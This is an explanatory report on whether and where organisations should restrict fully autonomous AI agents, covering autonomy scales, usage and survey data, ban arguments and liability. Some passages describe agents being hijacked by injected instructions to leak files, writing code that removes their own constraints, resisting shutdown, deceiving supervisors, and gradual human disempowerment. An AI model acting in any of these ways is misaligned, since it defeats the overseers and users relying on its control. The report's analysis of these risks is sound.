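# Whether and where to restrict fully autonomous AI in organisations

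## What does it mean for an AI system to run without human approval?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, in pursuit of a goal. Where a chatbot might only draft a reply to an angry customer, an agent can also send it, look up the order and issue a refund. Organisations can therefore delegate whole tasks to agents, including the decisions. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. These figures don't show how many of the agents act without human approval.

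There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. OpenAI's definition depends on whether the system works without the user, and Anthropic's on whether the model controls how the work is done. A system can meet one definition but not the other, which complicates attempts to grade autonomy or write rules about it.

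### One refund, three arrangements

A customer tells an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her £40 back. The shop's AI agent reads the message, finds the order, compares the date with the returns policy and concludes that the shop owes her the money.

In one version of the shop, the agent must now stop and place the case in a queue with a recommendation. An employee looks at the order and the photograph, then clicks to approve or refuse the payment. The payment goes out only after the employee approves it, so the customer has to wait if the employee is away. This is called having a human in the loop, which means a person must approve an action or decision before it takes effect. The agent's request for permission to take that one action is called an approval prompt.

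Another shop lets the agent pay refunds straight away while an employee watches them on a screen and can stop the agent if something looks wrong. Engineers call this a human on the loop. By the time the employee spots a mistaken refund, the money has gone, so stopping the agent mostly protects later payments, and only if it can be done quickly. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that had exceeded its cost limits. Overspending on AI is a different problem from issuing bad refunds, but a shop that took that long to stop its agent would get little protection from having someone watch the screen.

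In the last version, no person is involved when the agent pays, writes to the customer and closes the ticket. Someone may read the log at the end of the quarter.

An AI system is fully autonomous when it makes decisions and carries them out without a person approving any of them beforehand. A refund that the AI issues while an employee watches on a screen meets this definition, as does one it issues unattended. A ban on full autonomy that used this definition would therefore also forbid the supervised refund, unless it made an exception for supervision.

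### Ability, permission and oversight

In arguments about autonomous AI, people often conflate what a system can do, what its owner lets it do, and how closely anyone watches it. The refund agent may be able to issue a payment of £10,000, but the shop may have given it credentials that only allow payments up to £50. A supervisor may read every case or one in twenty. The shop can change any of these without changing the others. If it switches to a stronger model, the agent becomes more capable, but the £50 limit and the level of supervision stay the same.

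Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their framework on the distinction between an agent's autonomy and its agency. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without the user's involvement, and agency as its capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends heavily on its tools. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator has very little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it works through large volumes of sums in the background all day without supervision. An agent with dozens of tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. On this view, developers choose how much autonomy to give an agent, and using a more capable model does not require them to give it more.

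The test they propose for measuring autonomy is less precise than the definition. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks and assigns it the highest level if it passes. If it fails, a helper assists it a little more in each round until it succeeds. But an agent can fail alone because its designers made it stop and ask or because it is not good enough at the work, and the resulting grade does not distinguish between these causes.

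### Two scales of autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems from zero to four stars by how much of a program's flow the model controls. The refund examples in the last column are this report's additions.

| Stars | Level | What the model controls | A refund system of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | The model summarises the complaint for an employee |
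| 1 | Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | The model picks between "pay" and "refuse" |
| 2 | Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | The model selects the refund function and fills in the order number and the amount |
| 3 | Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to carry on | The model checks the order, asks for a photograph, looks at stock, then pays or offers a replacement |
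| 4 | Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The model writes a script that finds every similar complaint and refunds them all |

At the bottom of this scale, people have full control. At one star they still decide how everything works, while the system decides when. At three stars they decide only which functions exist, and at four the table lists only the system as in control. The table and the text define this top level slightly differently. The table describes a fully autonomous agent as one that creates and executes new code, and in the text Mitchell and colleagues add that it does so "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to a sealed test environment meets the table's definition but arguably not the text's, and many of today's coding tools work in some such environment.

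Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role rather than the program's structure. To show that nothing else needs to change, they use the same model, tools and request at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*. She does the research herself, and the agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when she clicks a button and completes her code. At level 2 she is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, they divide the tasks, and she can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 she is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does the work, and asks her questions such as which literature deserves a closer look. She can comment, pause it and ask for changes. At level 4 she is an *approver*. The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs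 her approval, for instance when a database requires a password or when she has to confirm the format it has chosen for the report. At level 5 she is an *observer*. The agent delivers a finished report, and she can read the activity logs, but her only control is an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. In the kettle refund that is the customer, but the person whose approval matters works for the shop. The scale therefore makes sense for organisations only if the employee counts as the user. Even then, it has no separate level for a system that nobody looks at. A shop with an alert employee beside the off-switch and a shop with an unread log file are both at level 5.

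Now take a very plain refund system: a program with two branches, "pay" and "refuse", and a model that reads the complaint and picks one. No employee sees the case. Mitchell and colleagues' scale gives it one star out of four, since programmers wrote both branches and the model merely chooses. By the user's role it belongs at level 5, because no employee has any part in the decision. (The fit is imperfect. Feng and colleagues describe level 5 agents as planning over long periods, and a two-way switch plans nothing. They do allow that an agent of modest ability can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.)

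The ranking is reversed for a coding agent that writes and runs new programs but must ask its user before every action. It earns all four stars, but Feng and colleagues say an agent that has to consult its user each time acts with "a low level of autonomy". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way under its default settings, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). When a user switches off the approval prompts, Claude Code moves most of the way up Feng and colleagues' scale but still has four stars.

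The choice of scale determines which systems a restriction covers. A prohibition at four stars would cover the coding agent but not the refund switch, even though a customer whose claim was wrongly refused would complain about the switch. A prohibition at level 5 would do the reverse. Neither scale measures the stakes. A system that refuses a £40 refund for a kettle and one that refuses a disability benefit can rank the same on both, which is why frameworks for setting permissions also use other criteria.

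### How much autonomy people grant in practice

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, a company that sells agents. In February 2026 it published an analysis of a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from the public interface on which customers build their own products. The analysis also covered usage of Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions, including samples of half a million interactive sessions and turns. For privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the traffic by hand, so they had Claude classify it, scoring each tool call in context from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

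About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible (Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer), but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

The 73% covers much more than approval beforehand, because it counts human involvement "in some way". Anthropic also treats it as an upper bound. When its researchers checked classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for example when a person's message was just material for the agent to moderate. The figure could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review the results later, where Anthropic can't see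 it. It is best read as a rough estimate of how often a person is involved at all.

Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Complex work may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom.

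Usage data from Claude Code gives some support to that second explanation. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval prompts in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share passes 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is the time between Claude starting work and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

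That is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they look. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is ordinary steering, and none of it shows that users catch the errors that matter. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving every action. Claude also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it, but Anthropic cannot say whether it stopped at the right moments.

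Most stretches of unsupervised work were short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic compares this with an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. It concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is loose, because METR estimates how long a human would need for a task, while Anthropic measured how long the software ran. By November 2026, METR's estimate for public models had risen to up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

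It is doubtful how far these findings apply to a shop, a bank or a ministry. The data cover one company's models. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to long jobs with many small steps, and so to programming. As Anthropic notes, code is unusually easy to supervise from a distance, because people can run and test it before release. Some of the riskiest activity was probably security testing. The sample also contained agents trading cryptocurrency, with an average autonomy score of 7.7, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades took place.

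Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, in data running to April 2026, to see whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. This question is less specialised than the earlier ones, but the evidence still covers only software.

### What firms say they permit

For other kinds of work, the evidence comes mainly from surveys of business leaders, which seem to contradict each other. In late 2025, a quarterly poll of US executives by KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, found that 60% of firms restricted agents' access to sensitive data without human oversight, and that nearly half used human-in-the-loop controls in high-risk workflows. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026), a trade-press article, gives second-hand figures from a KPMG survey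 of technology leaders released in October 2026. In that survey, the share of firms that had identified high-risk uses in which AI may not decide autonomously rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter.

A jump that large calls for caution. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026), the report for the preceding quarter, gives no figure for barred uses, so it can't be used to check the 22%. It does give a sample size of 100 leaders. If the autumn sample was about the same size, chance alone could move the difference by some 12 percentage points either way, far less than 45. But other answers in the series also change sharply. In the same June report, the share of leaders who counted access to cheaper models among the factors shaping their strategy had risen by 40 points in a quarter. Actual policy seldom changes that fast across an industry. More technology firms probably bar autonomy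 somewhere than did in the spring, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Krishna (2026) reports the opposite trend in *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*, a post on the blog of JumpCloud, which sells software for managing identities and access. The share of organisations requiring a human to review high-risk actions before they happen fell from 40% to 25% in six months, while the share letting agents take such actions with no human in the loop rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review after the fact. Krishna does not give the sample size or question wording. The three current shares add up to 95%, which suggests that each organisation chose one answer to a single question. If so, around 70% of these organisations let high-risk actions go ahead before anyone has looked at them.

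Both sets of numbers could be accurate. According to Blake, KPMG asked whether firms had identified high-risk uses where autonomy is off limits, so a firm that forbids a single such use could answer yes. JumpCloud asked what happens when an agent takes a high-risk action. A bank could forbid its agents to decide on loans and, in the same month, stop requiring sign-off when they change a production database. It would then contribute to both the rise in KPMG's survey and the fall in JumpCloud's.

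The term "human-in-the-loop" adds to the confusion. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) of 204 leaders of firms with at least $1 billion in revenue, 52% named a "human-in-the-loop" model as their top approach to limiting the risk of agents over the following six to twelve months. In KPMG's description, a person validates outputs but does not oversee each action or decision. In the shop, that could mean an employee checks the day's refunds at five o'clock, after the money has been paid out. An executive might call this a human in the loop, while the firm's IT staff call it review after the fact.

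Executives also tend to know more about their firm's policy than about what happens in practice. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) cites a report by the security company Delinea in which 99.7% of IT and security leaders said they had a formal policy on what data agents may reach. Often no technical control enforced that policy. If an agent's written limit is £50 but its credentials allow £10,000, it can in practice pay £10,000. EY (2026) likewise concluded from a survey of senior AI executives that firms' controls were not keeping up with their deployment of autonomous systems. EY and KPMG sell advice on such controls and JumpCloud sells the software, so all three stand to gain if readers worry about the gap.

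## What is the case for banning fully autonomous AI agents outright?

The most direct argument for a ban comes from Mitchell and colleagues, four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Their conclusion applies to every developer, whatever the agent is for, and they reach it in five steps:

1. The more control people cede to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
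2. Some of those risks are to human life.
3. An unsafe agent also opens the way to breaches of privacy and security, and people who trust it too much make the damage worse.
4. Semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, have a better balance of benefit and risk.
5. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

Hijacking is their example of how one failure leads to others. An outsider slips an agent an instruction to send out confidential files, and can then use them to damage the user's reputation or finances and identify the next people to attack.

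To show that risk grows with autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research. They collected statements about what agents do and the resulting benefits and harms, identified recurring selling points, and listed fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy, efficiency and safety. They then considered what happens to each value as a system moves up their scale of autonomy, from a model that only processes text to an agent that writes and runs new code.

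The paper identifies three patterns in how autonomy affects risk. Inherent risks come from the underlying language model and exist at every level of autonomy. Amplified risks get worse as autonomy increases. In the countervailing pattern, more autonomy brings both gains and losses. A value can show more than one pattern. For example, language models produce false statements at every level, but a false statement in a summary is easy to correct, while errors in a long chain of actions compound. According to the paper's main text, autonomy amplifies the risks for nine of the fourteen values. The other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability) can gain as well as lose.

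Mitchell and colleagues' review sorts claims from other sources, some of them marketing material. They did not count accidents at each level of autonomy or compare rates of harm, so the review shows how autonomy could cause harm but not how much. Their finding that risk rises with autonomy also follows partly from their definitions. They define the higher levels by how little control people keep, and they count loss of control as a risk, so at least that risk has to rise.

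### Does rising risk justify a ban?

Suppose the shop from the kettle example lets its refund agent write its own scripts instead of choosing from ready-made functions. The change saves £3,000 a month in staff time but raises expected monthly losses from wrong refunds from £200 to £1,200. The shop is £2,000 a month better off, even though expected losses are six times as high. If customers bear some of those losses, a law could make the shop compensate them, so that it has to take the full cost into account. Rising risk alone therefore supports making organisations pay for the risk of autonomy, through liability or insurance, as much as it supports a ban.

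However, prices don't always work. No payment compensates a person who has died, and a small firm cannot pay for a very large loss. Insurers also struggle to set a premium when nobody can estimate how likely the harm is. Mitchell and colleagues give a reason to expect that problem at the top of their scale. At the lower levels, developers control which code an agent can reach and can use that control to, for example, block it from contacting third parties, but an agent that writes new code can cause breaches its developers never foresaw. If that is right, the top level differs in kind from the rest, which is the paper's best reason for drawing the line there.

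The appendix weakens that reason. Its assessment of each value at each level of autonomy already describes the safety risks of multi-step agents, one level below full autonomy, as "impossible to predict or prevent". If that is accurate, a ban on full autonomy alone is too narrow. If it is exaggerated, the equally stark entries for full autonomy may be too.

The danger to life supports a narrower rule than an outright ban. "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" gives autonomous surgeons and missile systems as examples of fatal risk, and its historical case is military. In 1980, computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. This is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, where a mistake is catastrophic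 and irreversible, but it is little reason to ban an agent that writes scripts to tidy a spreadsheet.

Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents, but their appendix lists benefits of full autonomy for six of the fourteen values, including the complete automation of complex processes. They may mean that semi-autonomous agents could deliver the same benefits, or that the harms outweigh them. Either claim needs a comparison, and their method doesn't weigh one value against another. For some values, autonomy can bring benefit or harm depending on the job. They note that an accurate agent saves more time as its autonomy increases, while an inaccurate one leaves people to trace and repair its mistakes. This favours deciding separately for each use whether to allow full autonomy.

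Some researchers who want full autonomy expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that humans should still keep some control over any such AI. This restates their position without showing that AI under some human control would still bring those benefits. Their opponents haven't shown that the benefits require full autonomy either.

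Mitchell has also described the aim in milder terms. In *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, a podcast episode from the Institute for Security and Technology, she spoke of shifting attention to the areas where the field most needs innovation, which are guardrails, security and the handling of privacy breaches. She said developers were deploying agents without matching advances in these areas. On this view, calling for a ban means demanding that safeguards come first, and the case for a ban weakens as safeguards improve.

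### Would the ban cover today's coding agents?

Many firms already use agents that write and run code, so the wording of a ban matters greatly. Mitchell and colleagues oppose systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Developers often confine a coding agent to a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps it from reaching the firm's other computers. If a sandbox counts as a constraint, so might a spending cap, a list of permitted websites or ordinary file permissions, and the ban would cover hardly any business tools. If a sandbox doesn't count, the ban covers nearly every coding agent, including those that ask for approval before each command.

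The reason they give for the rule suggests a test somewhere between these readings. They object to complete freedom to write and run code because it could allow an agent to override human control, so the test is whether the agent's code can remove its constraints. If an agent works in a sandbox with no network connection and no passwords, and its work reaches customers only after an engineer has read it, nothing it writes should be able to lift its limits, and the ban would not cover it. The ban would cover the same model if it had an administrator's credentials for the company's cloud account, which also holds the agent's own permissions, because it could write a script that gives it more.

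The test is hard to apply because a firm would have to show that an agent cannot get out of its sandbox, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call for new ways to verify that agents stay within their limits. A sandbox also restricts an agent only while it is working. If the firm deploys the finished code without reviewing it, any faults in it will still reach customers.

### Losing control one decision at a time

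The other main argument for a ban is that people could lose control of society even if no agent malfunctions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through a long series of delegations, each of which looks sensible.

One argument for a ban starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human work. A government that depends on clerks, soldiers and taxpayers has to keep them reasonably content, and a clerk can refuse an improper order. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both forms of influence weaken. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The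 damage also spreads between systems, since a company can use its wealth to influence the law and then profit from the change. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and they cannot reverse the process.

A smaller version could happen inside one organisation. Suppose a town council lets an AI system decide parking appeals, then housing applications, then school places. Each change is reasonable on its own, because it saves money and the decisions are as good as before. But the officers who used to decide these cases leave, and nobody trains replacements. Some years later, the councillors want to take housing decisions back and find that no one on the staff knows how to make them.

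Competition pushes organisations to give up human oversight, according to Kulveit and colleagues, because those that keep people in charge are slower and have higher costs than rivals that do not. A firm might prefer that every firm keep oversight and still drop its own. This supports a binding rule, not just advice to be careful. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised a similar worry at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, the Washington Times (2025) reports. He said society could come to rely on AI it cannot understand, and might then "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone intending harm.

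Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as determining what happens to society and include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people interpret new technology, organise for and against it, and come into conflict over it, and any of this can divert or reverse a trend. Drawing on a history of military technology, he argues that an invention makes something possible, but people decide whether to pursue it.

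There is some evidence of such resistance. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. However, 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs, so the opposition may not reflect concern about whether AI decides housing applications.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people may protest, but argue that protest loses its force once employers and governments can manage without human work. They think checks and balances weaken for a similar reason, because the voters and officials who would do the checking are losing influence too. Jedlička expects society to react before or during the spread of AI, when people would still have leverage. He thinks this reaction, as well as AI itself, could cause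 some of the most serious disruption. A ban on autonomous agents would be one example of such a reaction.

Another objection is that a ban on full autonomy would do little to stop gradual disempowerment. The council could have complied with the ban by keeping one officer to click "approve" on every housing decision, and its staff would still have forgotten how to decide. Requiring the council to keep trained staff and have them decide a share of cases from scratch would address this loss of skill more directly. Kulveit and colleagues themselves regard limits on AI autonomy as mostly "stopgaps". A national ban would also leave a country's firms competing with foreign firms that have no such rule.

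### Certificates and codes of conduct

Feng and colleagues see autonomy as a choice that developers make, and they propose certifying it. An independent body would issue an "autonomy certificate" describing an agent's behaviour to other developers and agents. A bank could check the certificate before connecting a supplier's agent to its payment system. Certificates would help most where agents from different companies work together, since no single firm knows how they all behave. But a certificate restricts agents only when a regulator, insurer or customer refuses to accept an agent without the right one, and whoever refuses must still decide how much autonomy is too much for the job.

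In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that restricts how the models it builds itself may behave. The draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). A model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The draft is 37 pages long, and Microsoft intends it to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

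A company could run a model that follows this code perfectly and still have nobody approve its decisions. Accepting shutdown is useful only if someone notices a problem and gives the order. A refund agent that stops as soon as an employee tells it to may already have paid a thousand false claims overnight. The code addresses a different danger, that a model will resist correction. A ban on unapproved decisions would not remove that danger, because a model that deceives its supervisors can also deceive whoever approves its actions.

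Microsoft's other documents suggest that it objects only to unlimited autonomy. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* rejects "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy" in favour of systems that work within limits and tend to specialise. Microsoft's *AI code of conduct*, which sets terms for customers of its AI services, allows applications that decide or act autonomously, but requires customers to put strong technical controls on those decisions and actions. A shop or bank is therefore largely responsible for limiting the autonomy of the AI it uses.

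### The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, and in many cases should. Mills attributed this account to people familiar with internal discussions. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

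Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. The company told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied on the day the article appeared. Castro reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society, which he opposes, with AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or writing software. He thinks task automation can save lives and bring economic gains, but that companies may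 need to slow or stop it where it threatens severe job losses, or where AI helps to build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, meaning that they used phrases such as "human control" without changing much about what they build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with the criticism. All these executives sell systems that automate work, and the slogans show little about how much autonomy their products have. None of the reported statements calls for a ban on autonomous agents in business.

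Mitchell and colleagues treat danger to life as the strongest reason to keep people in control. Mills attributes to Amodei and others the opposing view that, once AI has proved safer than people, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Self-driving cars are the usual example. Which view is right depends partly on the evidence available for a given task. Cars make so many journeys that researchers can compare the crash rates of human and AI drivers. No comparable record exists for false nuclear alarms, and collecting one would be too dangerous. An argument that works for cars therefore gives little support for handing over rare decisions with catastrophic consequences.

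Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear enough when the task is writing software for a shop, but it is much less clear in public bodies, where it leaves many of the hardest cases open. A welfare office that lets AI decide disability claims from start to finish has automated a task, but the AI is also exercising the state's authority over each claimant.

### Development, deployment or particular decisions

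Mitchell and colleagues ask that nobody *develop* fully autonomous agents, but such agents require little development. Their table illustrates the top level of autonomy with two instructions, one that has a model create code and another that executes it. Anyone with a model that can program can add the instruction to execute. A government could therefore enforce the ban only by restricting code-writing models, which semi-autonomous tools also use. A ban on development is easier to imagine inside the few companies that build the most advanced models. It could, for example, forbid them to let AI create its successors without human supervision, which is one of the dangers Amodei names, but it would hardly affect the shop or the council.

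A ban on *deployment* would allow the shop to build its script-writing agent and test it on old complaints, but not to use it with real customers. The shop could then learn how often the agent goes wrong before anyone is harmed. The ban would need to distinguish clearly between trials and ordinary use, or a firm could call a permanent service a trial. It would also cover every use, so an agent that sorts a company's photographs would be banned along with one that operates on patients.

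The narrowest option is to forbid AI to take particular decisions alone, such as refusing a disability benefit or launching a weapon. This rule would apply however the software works, so it could cover even a program with two branches while leaving most coding tools unrestricted. It also fits the evidence better, because decisions differ in how much they endanger life and how hard they are to reverse. However, someone has to list the decisions in advance, and an agent that writes its own code may do something nobody thought to list, such as deleting the records that later benefit claims depend on. Such agents would also need limits on the systems they can reach.

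## Who answers for a decision that no person took?

People who oppose letting AI decide often quote a line attributed to IBM, that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces it to a Twitter user who apparently first posted a page containing it in 2017 and said the page came from a 1979 internal IBM training course. A flood destroyed the original in 2019, and an IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy. IBM's website nevertheless quotes the line at the top of an article by Bonderud, *AI decision-making* (2025).

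The argument that computers should not make decisions because they cannot be held accountable depends on an unstated premise, that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Organisations routinely separate the two. A minister answers to parliament for decisions by officials she has never met, and a restaurant owner answers for chicken the cook undercooked. If it is enough that somebody answers for a decision, a computer may make it as long as a person or organisation has taken on that duty.

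There is still some sense in having the same person make a decision and answer for it, because people who expect blame for a mistake usually take more care to avoid it. When someone else decides, the prospect of blame helps only if the person who would be blamed can influence the decision-maker. A restaurant owner, for example, can train the cook, taste the food and, if necessary, dismiss the cook. Much therefore depends on whether an organisation has similar control over its AI.

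### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that nobody controls a learning machine enough to be held responsible for what it does. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold a person responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. For ordinary machines, this principle divides responsibility clearly between operator and manufacturer. The manufacturer's manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results, just as a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. The manufacturer is responsible if the product does something else, such as a candle exploding.

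Learning upsets this division. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that adapts to traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. The delay isn't a sign of bad workmanship, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", meaning harms for which nobody can justly be blamed.

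Today's AI agents only partly fit this account. The model inside a refund agent usually stays the same between updates, so the shop can test the model it will run. More of the unpredictability comes from the instructions. *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains that language models let people describe a task much less exactly than programmers once had to. An agent may then misinterpret the description or do something unexpected. Matthias's problem remains because the shop can't predict what the agent will do with tomorrow's complaints.

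The shop can still foresee a good deal. If two refunds in every hundred went wrong in testing, it knows roughly how many will go wrong next month, even if it doesn't know which. It also chose to use the agent, set the £50 limit and decided how often to check the results. The ICO likewise says that developers and deployers lack full control over what an agent does but still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for the particular delay. Yet somebody could have prevented the harm when choosing and configuring the lift, so that seems the right place to look for responsibility.

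A book chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias himself describes one that troubles nobody. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. We don't blame the technician, and society bears the cost. That is much harder to accept when a family loses its housing benefit than when a vehicle is lost, especially if the organisation that caused the family's loss also saved money by removing the people who might have noticed.

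### Who pays?

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Blame requires some kind of fault, but a duty to pay often doesn't. In many countries, an employer must compensate people whom an employee injures in the course of work, even if the employer took care in hiring and training. Under product liability, a manufacturer can have to pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves carelessness. One reason for such rules is that whoever profits from an activity should bear its costs. Another is that employers and manufacturers are usually best placed to prevent the harm. Both reasons apply to a shop that runs a refund agent, although the agent is not legally an employee and countries differ on whether software counts as a product.

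The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights for about $1,640 and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with the correct rule.

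Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

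Courts had held companies to their computers' actions long before chatbots. McCarthy Tétrault's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) cites a 1972 American decision that held an insurer to a policy its computer had renewed. The judges reasoned that a computer follows its programmers: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." That reasoning works less well for a language model, since no programmer wrote its replies. Rivers didn't need it when Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot, because he held the airline responsible for what was on its own website.

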